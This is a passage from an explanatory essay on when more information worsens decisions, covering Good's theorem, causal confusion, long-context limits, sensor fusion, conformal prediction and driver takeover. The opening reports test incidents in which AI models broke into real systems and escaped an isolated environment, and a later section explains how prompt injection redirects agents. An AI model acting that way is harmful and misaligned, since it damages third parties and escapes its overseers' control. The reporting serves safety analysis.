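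The research model's behavior shows that an agent can draw the right inference without help. However, the model had already broken into a real system by then, so its inference limited the harm but did not prevent it. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the models faced different evidence.

The evidence most strongly supports firmer limits on action. All three incidents depended on the open connection, so closing it would have prevented them even if the models' assumptions were wrong. Anthropic also writes that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked this behaviour. It had switched those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them could have exposed the mistake earlier.

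Such limits still depend on what people know, since Anthropic and Irregular both believed the network was already closed. They can also fail against a capable model. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

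## Can more information make decisions worse?

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but still attacked it. Other systems have made worse decisions after receiving more information, although free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker in a fixed world.

Philosophers call this result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the proof to a decision-maker who isn't sure what she has observed, provided she revises her probabilities in the right way.

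*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) restates Good's theorem as the claim that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself. Exceptions should therefore occur when the better-informed version will reason badly or when its knowledge changes what someone else does, and both are common. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and looks for the error in the proof's assumptions.

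### A truck brakes

Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, gives an example in which a driver observes something correctly and does worse because of it. A car is considering a move into the lane on its left, where a truck is driving. The truck may be hiding another car one lane further over, and that car may cut in ahead of the truck. A braking truck is often a sign that this is happening. Xu assigns these probabilities and losses, where a negative loss is a gain:

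| Truck | Hidden car | Probability | Loss if our car stays in its lane | Loss if our car changes lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Keeps its lane | 0.04 | 0 | −1 |
| Brakes | Cuts in | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't brake | Keeps its lane | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't brake | Cuts in | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |

If our car doesn't look at the truck, changing lanes has an expected loss of −0.04 + 0.06 + 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.92. Staying in its lane has an expected loss of 0, so the car stays.

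Now suppose the car looks at the truck but doesn't consider what braking implies about the hidden car, and still uses the overall chance of a hidden car cutting in, which is 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15. When the truck brakes, the car calculates that changing lanes has an expected loss of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, a large gain, and pulls out. But the chance that a hidden car is cutting in when the truck brakes is 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 0.6, so the true expected loss is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The truck brakes a tenth of the time, so the overall expected loss is 0.02, and observing the truck has made the car worse off by that amount. The car, however, calculates an overall expected gain of 0.07.

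If the car does work out what the braking implies, it stays in its lane and its expected loss is 0 again. So seeing the truck is worth −0.02, predicting the hidden car from its braking is worth 0.02, and the two together are worth 0. Xu proves that the value of the two together can never be negative. Seeing the hidden car itself would bring an expected gain of 0.04, because our car could then change lanes safely in the 4% of cases where doing so helps.

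Xu chose the numbers to make the point. If a car were less than 50% likely to cut in when the truck brakes, the careless lane change would have been right. Still, software could plausibly make this mistake if one component tracks visible vehicles and another estimates the risk from hidden ones. The mistake violates the assumption that the decision-maker draws the right conclusion from what she sees. When that assumption fails, a partial improvement in perception can be worse than none, because it gives the system a reason to abandon a cautious default.

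A careful reasoner can also want to avoid information if she refuses to settle on a single set of probabilities. Suppose she can bet on a fair coin, winning £11 on heads and losing £10 on tails, which is worth 50p on average. A stranger who has seen the coin offers to tell her how it landed, and she has no idea how often he lies. Once he has spoken, the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. If she always plans for the worst case, she will then turn the bet down whatever he said, so beforehand she would pay up to 50p to keep him quiet. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) analyses worst-case decision-makers who would pay to avoid information, and Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't hold in general for people with imprecise beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian would settle on one probability that the stranger is lying, and if it were one half, she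 would take the bet whatever he said. Worst-case planning is common in safety engineering, so this exception may be less unusual than it seems.

### The brake light on the dashboard

In *imitation learning*, engineers record an expert at work and train a model to predict the expert's action from the observations available at the time. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two models learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out.

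In the recordings, the light and the braking nearly always occur together, so the first model learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the expert's actions very well. But when the model is driving, the light comes on only if the model brakes, and the model brakes only if the light is on, so it doesn't stop for pedestrians. The second model, which has to learn from the view of the road, drives well. De Haan and colleagues call the first model's error *causal misidentification*, and researchers now usually call it *causal confusion*.

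The researchers produced the same effect in simple control tasks and video games. In the games, they printed a small number on the screen that showed the player's previous move. In Pong, the model that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better than the one that didn't, and then played worse. They also point to results from an earlier team, led by Dequan Wang, which trained models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of where the car had just been:

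| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The model with less information did better on all three measures of driving, though the figures for interventions and collisions vary a lot between runs. It did worse on the usual test on recorded data. Recorded data can mislead engineers in either direction about whether an input is worth having. It makes the brake light look valuable, though using it is dangerous, and it made the fever model's record of outbreaks look nearly useless, though the record was very valuable in use.

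None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which assumes that the decision-maker's probabilities are right for her situation. The model learned how the light relates to braking when an expert is driving, and that relation changes as soon as the model takes over, so the model itself causes a distribution shift.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to let the system experiment. They trained one model that could work with any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the inputs that led to good results. In two of the simple tasks, a few dozen trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. Trial runs are less practical in a real car, so later researchers looked for methods that avoid them or need fewer. Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trained entirely on recorded data to address the most common form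 of the problem, in which a model given past observations learns to repeat its last action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, varied the starting conditions of each run to find out which inputs to hide from the model.

Recent work on robots shows how stubborn the problem is. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, trained a two-armed robot on four tasks that are impossible to do reliably without memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. They compared a model that sees only the present, a model that also sees frames from the whole recent past, and a model that sees the present plus a few key moments, such as when a drawer came open. A separate vision-language model picks out those moments. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

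| Task | Present view only | Full history | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11.1 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl | 40.0 | 25.0 | 65.0 |
| Swap a mug in a coffee machine | 0.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 |
| Take apart and rebuild a stack of blocks | 6.5 | 21.0 | 56.0 |
| Average | 14.4 | 12.8 | 53.6 |

The full history includes everything in the key moments and more, yet on two tasks the robot did worse with it than with either alternative. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping a handful when its gripper was empty, as though it were replaying a demonstration.

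Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of examples. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled human operators rarely fumble, so the robot's fumbles produce histories unlike any in its training data. In a simulated task, the researchers trained the model to report the one fact it needed, how many buttons it had pressed. Its counts became more accurate on the experts' recordings but less accurate on its own attempts, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. With more demonstrations of the mug task, the model with the full history eventually caught up with the one that used key moments. The extra information did harm only while the model had too few examples to learn how to use it, which supports collecting more examples at least as much as removing inputs.

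Driving software has a similar weakness. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a planner can get competitive scores using only the car's motion and route, and describes such shortcuts as an open problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) tries to fix this by processing the car's motion separately from the scene, so that the planner can't rely on the motion so easily.

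### More text than a model can use

Language models often become less accurate when more text surrounds a relevant fact, even though a perfect reader could skip whatever is irrelevant. Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 *tokens* (word fragments; a page of English has several hundred). Every model that did reasonably well at the shorter length did worse at the longer one. At the longer length, the models also more often invented answers about people and things that the documents never mentioned. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), accuracy in checking claims tended to fall as the input grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, even though the right evidence was always present. However, two Qwen3 models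 did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

Those experiments add both length and distracting content, so they can't show which one hurts performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate length by hiding the extra tokens from the model but keeping the gap they had occupied. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. They concluded that a long input hurts performance by itself, even if the model can find everything it needs.

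In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes Du and colleagues' conclusion for simple lookups. Liu gave small open models one sentence stating the secret code for something, such as "the river", surrounded it with other text, and asked for the code. When the padding was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed between 96% and 100% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu hid the padding from the model, as Du and colleagues did, accuracy at that length dropped to about half. Hidden tokens leave long gaps that don't occur in training, so the gaps may have caused much of the loss that Du and colleagues attributed to length. Their conclusion may still be right for reasoning. On a standard exam, the same small model scored 59% with no padding, 58% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36% with the same amount of blank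 space.

Liu's more striking result is that accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the padding consisted of sentences in the same form as the one with the answer. This is weaker evidence of limited processing than it appears, because some of the added sentences gave a different code for the river and nothing in the text showed which code was right. Even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In shorter inputs, the models were right at least 97% of the time when there was no contradiction and 25% to 52% of the time when there was at least one, which is roughly the rate expected from picking at random among the codes given. The experiment is therefore better evidence that adding false statements reduces accuracy than that adding true ones does.

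These models are all small or no longer new, and the best models have since improved. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of finding one of eight similar passages in about a million tokens of text, while its older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. But 76% is still well below what a reader unaffected by extra text would score. Until models reach that level, a developer who can pick out the relevant documents has a good reason to leave out the rest.

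### When everyone else knows too

In the cases so far, the fault was in the system that received the information. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows that a true, free and public fact can leave everybody worse off even when they all reason perfectly.

Here is a simple version of his argument. Ann's field yields 200 sacks of corn in a wet year and 80 in a dry one, and Ben's yields the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Together they always harvest 280 sacks, so they can agree in advance to share equally and be sure of 140 each. Now suppose somebody publishes a perfect forecast before they agree. If the year will be wet, Ann has no reason to share, and if it will be dry, Ben has none. Each therefore faces an even chance of 200 or 80 sacks. The average is still 140, but they can no longer insure each other against a bad year.

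Hirshleifer measures satisfaction by the logarithm of the amount of corn, so each extra sack matters less than the one before. On that scale, an even chance of 200 or 80 sacks is as good as a guaranteed √(200 × 80), or about 126 sacks. Each farmer would give up as many as 13 sacks to stop the forecast from being published. Once it is public, reading it harms neither farmer, because the insurance has already gone. The harm comes from publishing the forecast, and Good's theorem covers only the decision to read it.

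The forecast does Ann and Ben no harm if they agree to share before it appears. Hirshleifer also notes that public information becomes useful if people can change what they produce in response, for example by planting another crop, and this gain may outweigh the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* examines the same conflict and finds conditions in which public information leaves society worse off even if it is precise and free.

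A secret forecast has the opposite effect. In Hirshleifer's example, the only person who knows that the better year is coming can sell his claims on corn in the other year and end up with 333 units instead of 200. The community has no more corn than before, so his entire gain comes at other people's expense. When a company or an army profits from seeing more than its rivals, that is good evidence that information is valuable to have, but not that everyone would gain if everyone had it.

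Information can also hurt the person who receives it if others know she will have it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two firms that make the same product and choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 120 minus the total output, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If the first firm knows that the second will see its choice before responding, the first produces 60 and the second's best reply is 30. The first firm then earns 1,800, and the second earns 900, which is 700 less than when it could not see the first firm's choice.

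The second firm can't avoid this loss by ignoring what it has seen. Once the first firm has made 60 units, producing 40 anyway would earn the second firm only 800. It would have to convince its rival in advance that it wasn't going to look. Good's theorem requires *act-state independence*, meaning that the decision-maker's choice doesn't change how likely the different states of the world are. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that the theorem's guarantee breaks down in games because this condition fails. Here, the second firm's decision to look changes how much the first firm produces.

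The harm can also depend on the amount of information. In a game from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), a little information about an opponent's move helps a player, but past a certain threshold the opponent switches to a safe option to avoid being exploited, and both players get nothing. Self-driving cars may face a milder version of this problem. If pedestrians know that a car always detects them and brakes, they have less reason to wait at the kerb, so the car may make slower progress than one with less reliable detection that pedestrians trust less to stop.

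### False inputs

Every input added to a system is something an attacker might falsify. For example, a false satellite signal can't send a ship off course if the ship doesn't use satellite navigation.

In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin steered a 65-metre yacht off its course in the Mediterranean by feeding it a false position, with the permission of those on board. The yacht's electronic chart showed it travelling along the planned line. This technique, called *spoofing*, has since become routine near war zones. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated that it affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August. A false position also disrupts other equipment that relies on it. Crews cruising miles above the ground have received urgent warnings to pull up, and if they learn to ignore those warnings, they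 lose the protection of a safety system that worked before the spoofing.

In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues deceived lidar as well, using false laser returns to make driving software from the Chinese company Baidu detect a nonexistent obstacle just ahead. They succeeded about 75% of the time, and in a simulation the car braked hard. These were controlled experiments on one company's software, and nobody seems to have documented a criminal doing this on a public road.

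Language-model agents have the most exposed inputs, since almost anyone can write a web page or send an email. In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into a document for an agent to follow. The model receives its user's instructions and the document's contents as one stream of text, and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that planted instructions had succeeded in 23.6% of tests against an agent that operates a web browser, and in 11.2% after the company added safeguards. That November, it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, in a different test, and said this was still a meaningful risk.

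The risk of a successful attack grows with the amount an agent reads. Suppose one page in a thousand contains a malicious instruction and the agent obeys one such instruction in a hundred. An attack then succeeds in about one task in 10,000 if the agent opens 10 pages per task, and in about one in 100 if it opens 1,000.

Defenders of rich sensing can reply that extra inputs also expose false ones. A navigator who compares the satellite position with the coastline on her radar will notice if they don't match. Suppose an attacker can falsify any given sensor 10% of the time. With three independent sensors, the chance that at least one reading is false rises to 27%. But if the system goes with the majority, it acts on a false reading only when the attacker falsifies at least two sensors at once, and the chance of that is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single sensor.

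Whether more physical sensors improve decisions probably depends on how the software combines their data. Junjie Shen and colleagues studied Baidu's positioning software in 2020, which merges satellite signals with lidar and motion sensors. They could push a simulated car off the road in at least 97% of attempts by falsifying only the satellite signals, because the software sometimes trusted the satellite position far more than the lidar or motion sensors.

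Comparing sources to catch a false one is much less effective for documents than for sensors. Three sensors aimed at the same road measure the same thing, so two accurate readings can outvote a false one. Three web pages usually cover different facts, and a malicious instruction in one of them can do harm if the agent obeys it even once, whatever the other pages contain.

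## How can a system act safely on an incomplete picture?

The weakness in Baidu's positioning software was in its *sensor fusion*, the step that combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. When done well, fusion is the most direct way to act on readings that are each incomplete or unreliable.

### Combining sensors

A car's radar and camera both estimate the distance to a truck ahead. Suppose that neither has any bias and that their errors are unrelated. The *variance* of a sensor is its average squared error. Let it be 1 for the radar and 4 for the camera, which means typical errors of one metre and two metres. The software multiplies the radar's reading by a weight w and the camera's by 1 − w, then adds the two. The variance of the result is

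w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4

This is smallest where its slope, 2w − 8(1 − w), equals zero, so the best w is 0.8. The variance is then 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which is lower than the variance of the radar alone. A plain average of the two readings would have a variance of 1.25, so adding the camera that way would make the estimate worse. The general rule, called *inverse-variance weighting*, is to weight each sensor in proportion to one divided by its variance. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, applies this rule repeatedly, treating its prediction from a moment ago as one more reading.

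Combining the sensors reduces the typical error only from 1 metre to 0.89, and this gain depends on their errors being unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, so that the radar and camera tend to be wrong in the same direction, the same weights give a variance of 1.12, which is worse than using the radar alone. The software would still calculate a variance of 0.8. With that much correlation, the best weight for the camera is zero.

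Independence matters even more when sensors fail completely. If the radar and camera each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both are out for 0.01% of the time, or about three minutes in 500 hours of driving. But suppose a single cause, such as ice across the front of the car, disables both for 0.5% of the time, and each also fails separately for about another 0.5%. Each sensor still fails 1% of the time, so an engineer who tested them one by one would see no difference. But both are now out for about 0.5% of the time, or two and a half hours, and a third sensor behind the same ice would hardly help. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables or misleads several sensors at once.

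Engineers guard against shared causes of failure by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles and giving them separate mountings and power supplies, which adds cost and weight. But different kinds of sensor can still rely on the same software to interpret their data. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drove two cars with driver assistance towards obstacles on a closed track. Both cars had several cameras and radars, but at 60 km/h neither recognised an overturned car, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. The researchers suggest that the software had never learned what an overturned car looks like. If they are right, adding another radar to the same software might well not have helped. They expect lidar, which neither car had, to improve detection.

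### Noticing that the view has got worse

Fog can raise the camera's variance from 4 to 100. If the software keeps its old weights, the variance of the combined estimate rises to 0.64 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.64, and the typical error is more than twice what the radar alone would give. The software has to detect the degradation so that it can change the weights.

A system can estimate how well it is sensing in several ways. It can examine the raw signal, since glare saturates many pixels at once and fog reduces contrast. It can compare what it detects with what it should detect. If a map puts a road sign 150 metres ahead and the camera does not detect it until it is 40 metres away, something is probably obscuring the view. The system can also track how often its sensors disagree. In this example, the radar and camera would differ by more than 6.7 metres about 0.3% of the time in clear weather and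 about half the time in fog, so a few large differences in a row are strong evidence of trouble. As with the 737 MAX's two vanes, however, the disagreement does not show which sensor is at fault.

Engineers can also train a classifier on labelled images of fog, glare and dust. Tesla seems to have done this, because NHTSA asked in a July 2026 letter for the size of the training data behind two programs, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for their counts of correct and false alarms.

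The hardest case is an image with nothing in it, because the road could be empty or the camera could be unable to see it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a stopped truck is ahead, and that the camera misses such a truck 1% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog. If the camera detects nothing, the chance of a truck falls to about 0.01% in clear weather but only to about 0.6% in fog. A car that fails to detect the fog and uses the clear-weather miss rate will therefore underestimate the danger about sixtyfold.

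The check has to be fast as well as accurate. NHTSA asks Tesla for the time that passes at each stage:

- from when something that obscures the view first appears to when the system recognises it;
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
- from detection to the alert;
- from the alert to disengagement.

All of this has to happen early enough for the driver to react and stop the car before it reaches a hazard. A car travelling at 90 km/h needs about 45 metres to stop under hard braking. If fog hides a stopped truck until it is 100 metres away, the software and the driver have 55 metres, or 2.2 seconds, to react. If the software takes one second to recognise the problem and alert the driver, she has 1.2 seconds left, which is less than most people need. The software therefore has to alert her to the fog before the truck is in view. In the Tesla crashes, the alert came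 too late or not at all.

A crash in China in October 2022 shows how badly a handover to the driver can fail. In Li and colleagues' reconstruction, a car with driver assistance was taking a motorway exit at 111 km/h when the system stopped steering, 2.4 seconds before the car hit the guardrail. The system switched off completely about 0.65 seconds later, without any warning. The driver reacted 0.75 seconds before the impact. On the test track, lane-departure warnings came between 0.42 and 0.79 seconds before the cars left their lane, and the lane-keeping functions switched off as soon as the warning sounded.

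### Declining to answer

When a system detects that it is uncertain, it can leave the decision to a person. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and refers all other cases. Suppose 800 of 1,000 medical images are easy and 200 are hard, and a model is right on 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. It makes 16 + 60 = 76 mistakes. If its confidence separates the two groups perfectly, referring the 200 hard images to a specialist cuts the model's mistakes to 16. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a referral. If a mistake is twenty times as bad, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 95%.

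This relies on the model's confidence meaning something. *Conformal prediction* is a popular way to get a guarantee from a model whose confidence may be badly calibrated, and it produces a list of possible answers instead of one. For a model that chooses among three diagnoses, it works like this:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training, say 99 photographs with known diagnoses.
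2. Score each photograph by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Put the scores in order and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new photograph, list every diagnosis that would score 0.7 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least a 30% chance.

The correct diagnosis for the new photograph also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. Statisticians call the new case and the other 99 *exchangeable* if the order in which they arrived carries no information. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the list has at least a 90% chance of including the correct diagnosis. This chance is the list's *coverage*. The argument holds even for a poor model, which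 produces longer lists.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, advise against accepting the model's answer whenever its list has one diagnosis and calling a specialist only when it has more. The guarantee that a list contains the correct diagnosis holds on average over all patients, and may not hold for the short lists alone. Suppose the only possible diagnoses are "benign" and "malignant". A system could reach 90% coverage by giving one correct answer 80% of the time, both answers 10% of the time and one wrong answer 10% of the time. It could also reach 90% by giving both answers 90% of the time and one wrong answer 10% of the time, in which case every single-diagnosis answer would be wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend methods that directly guarantee accuracy on the cases the model answers. These methods need enough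 labelled cases, and if the model refuses too many, too few remain to support a strong guarantee.

Average coverage can also hide dangerously low coverage in one group. In a test by Mehrtens and colleagues on seven skin conditions, coverage met its target overall, but it was too high for ordinary moles and too low for every other condition, including melanoma. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, reports 90% coverage across hospital patients but only 82% in one group. Surprisingly, this group had few gaps in its records. This may be because doctors order more tests for patients who are harder to assess.

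### When the guarantee weakens

The guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, and distribution shift breaks that condition. Suppose the cutoff covers 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of cases are easy, coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If a hospital then starts receiving equal numbers of easy and hard cases, coverage falls to 82.5%, even though the model and cutoff have not changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) also describes the opposite case, in which an easier mix gives more coverage than the user asked for.

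When conditions change, coverage, the probability that the list includes the right answer, can fall by no more than the *total variation distance* between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two, and the list including the right answer is one such event. *C-GRPO* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems, and coverage stayed above the bound even on graduate-level science questions. But using the bound requires knowing how far conditions have shifted, and a large shift makes it useless.

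Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much coverage can fall when the data changes. He trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on the first months of the pandemic, and tested them on later data. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests detected a distribution shift on all eight tasks, so they were no help in separating harmless shifts from harmful ones. Heavy reliance on a single input was a better warning sign, but it gave false alarms and worked mainly for one family of models. On the worst tasks, the models also became more confident as they made more errors, so a rule of abstaining when confidence is low would have missed many of those errors.

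Recalibration can restore the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and coverage fell short at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored it. Every new clinic would need its own calibration set, and Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) point out in *A critical perspective on finite sample conformal prediction theory in medical applications* that large sets are often infeasible in medicine. The guarantee holds on average for a calibration set of any size, but the cutoff varies more from one set to another when the sets are small. With 19 cases, the true coverage is typically six or seven percentage points above or below 90%, compared with about one point with 999.

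Some methods need no new labels. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) estimates the lost coverage from unlabelled cases. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses as labels, which recovers some of the coverage but makes the lists longer.

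### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows that abstention can have drawbacks. In Thailand, nurses had been photographing patients' retinas and sending the images to specialists elsewhere, who sometimes read them weeks later. Google's software could give a result in minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics using the software. Google had designed it to refuse photographs that were not clear enough, and it refused 21% of the 1,838 that nurses submitted in the first months.

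The refusals were a safety feature, and the threshold for them had looked prudent in the laboratory. But few clinics had a room that staff could darken, so poor photographs were common. Patients whose photographs the software rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital on another day. Many made trips they probably didn't need. Some nurses were frustrated because they believed they could see that a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

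A larger Thai trial had better results. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened at clinics between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. The system found 91% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists found 85%. It is less clear whether the trial solved the problem of rejected photographs, because the 31.5% of patients whom clinics referred includes referrals for disease, poor eyesight and unusable images.

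A system that declines to judge an unusable image only postpones the decision, and the patient may already have the disease. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 3,567 people had unusable photographs at their first screening. At the next one, 62% had no sign of disease, 10% had it, and 28% had unusable photographs again. Some of that 10% may have developed the disease between the two screenings. Declining to answer protects the patient only if somebody with a better view makes the decision in time.

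### Looking again, playing safe, keeping a way back

A nurse with a blurred photograph can take another. Suppose a retake uses 1 unit of everyone's time, a trip to the specialist uses 10, and a clear photograph would make the trip unnecessary. A retake is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10%. If the first retake works 60% of the time, the second 20% and the third 5%, she should take at most two. The same reasoning applies to the agent listening for the tiger, or to a language-model agent deciding whether to open another file.

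When no further observation is available, the system can look for an action that is acceptable in every plausible state, which greatly reduces the need for accurate probabilities. In the earlier example of the parked van, slowing down lost 1 unit and hitting a child lost 10,000, so the car should slow whenever the chance of a child is above about one in 10,000. Nobody has good statistics on children behind vans, but a rough estimate is enough because the car should slow whether the true chance is one in 50 or one in 5,000.

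Almost anything is possible, so a system that plans for the worst case has to limit itself to plausible dangers. A car that guarded against every conceivable danger would never set out, and one that brakes hard at shadows may cause the driver behind to hit it. Engineers therefore have to decide which dangers count as plausible before the car is on the road. Worst-case caution makes most sense when the possible harm is far greater than what is lost by avoiding it and the probabilities are too uncertain for a more precise calculation.

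A reversible step is often better than either acting fully or doing nothing. In the earlier example, a user told an agent to delete "the old branch" of a software project. The agent could delete the branch it thinks the user means, archive that branch so that someone can restore it, or ask. Suppose deleting the right branch gains 10 points and deleting the wrong one loses 100. Archiving the right one gains 9, because it leaves some clutter, and archiving the wrong one loses 2. Asking loses 1, but the agent then deletes the right branch for certain.

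| How sure the agent is | Delete | Archive | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −12.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

With these numbers, asking is best until the agent is about 99.1% sure. If the user is asleep, archiving is better than deleting whenever the agent is less than 99% sure. The agent gives up very little by archiving and avoids nearly all of the harm.

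Being able to undo an action helps only if someone might learn something later and act on it. An archived branch doesn't help if the system erases it after a week and the user notices the mistake after two. Writing about the development of wild land in 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that the chance of better information gives planners an extra reason to wait before doing something irreversible, even if they don't mind risk. But waiting also does harm when the situation is getting worse, as it does for a patient with sepsis.

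### Stopping, or handing over

Companies can also keep a system out of situations it handles badly, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off faster roads where flooding was likely. Restricting the operating conditions reduces service somewhat and can be very effective, but conditions may change during a journey. A car that enters fog it was never meant to drive in needs a *fallback*, a safer mode it can switch to.

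Stopping is a good fallback on a quiet street, where a stationary car is mostly a nuisance, but it can be deadly in the lane of a foggy motorway. A driver coming up behind at 108 km/h who can see 100 metres ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking and needs another 64 to stop, a total of 109 metres, so she hits the car. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying, as the redesigned 737 MAX does when its flight-control software shuts off. Whether stopping is safe can also depend on how long it lasts. An insulin pump can usually stop for half an hour without harm, but stopping overnight can put a person with type 1 diabetes in hospital.

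In *conditional automation*, the car drives itself and the driver is the fallback, allowed to watch a film but required to take over when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to respond, measured from the signal to their first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases from the literature, average times in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

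The mean is a poor guide to safety because a minority of drivers take much longer. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, participants took 3.98 seconds on average, but the slowest took 16.30. Many researchers give drivers seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may not be enough for most drivers in real conditions. The studies they reviewed recommend between 5 and 15 seconds.

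Drivers can respond quickly to a takeover request without responding well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with seven. In another study, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted actual takeover times from recommended warning times and found that drivers needed about six seconds beyond their first response. Very early requests can also fail, because drivers may mistake them for false alarms.

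Li and colleagues propose much shorter minimums of 4.12 seconds for an obstacle and 1.87 for a car leaving its lane, but these figures deserve little weight. The researchers got the first by adding the 2.72-second average from earlier studies to the 1.40 seconds that remained before a collision when their own drivers took over. But they had told the drivers to intervene once a collision was two seconds away or less, so the 1.40 partly reflects that instruction. The second figure adds the same 1.40 seconds to the length of one car's brief warning, which reflects how late the warning came rather than how long a driver needs. The study had only two drivers, both young, experienced and expecting trouble.

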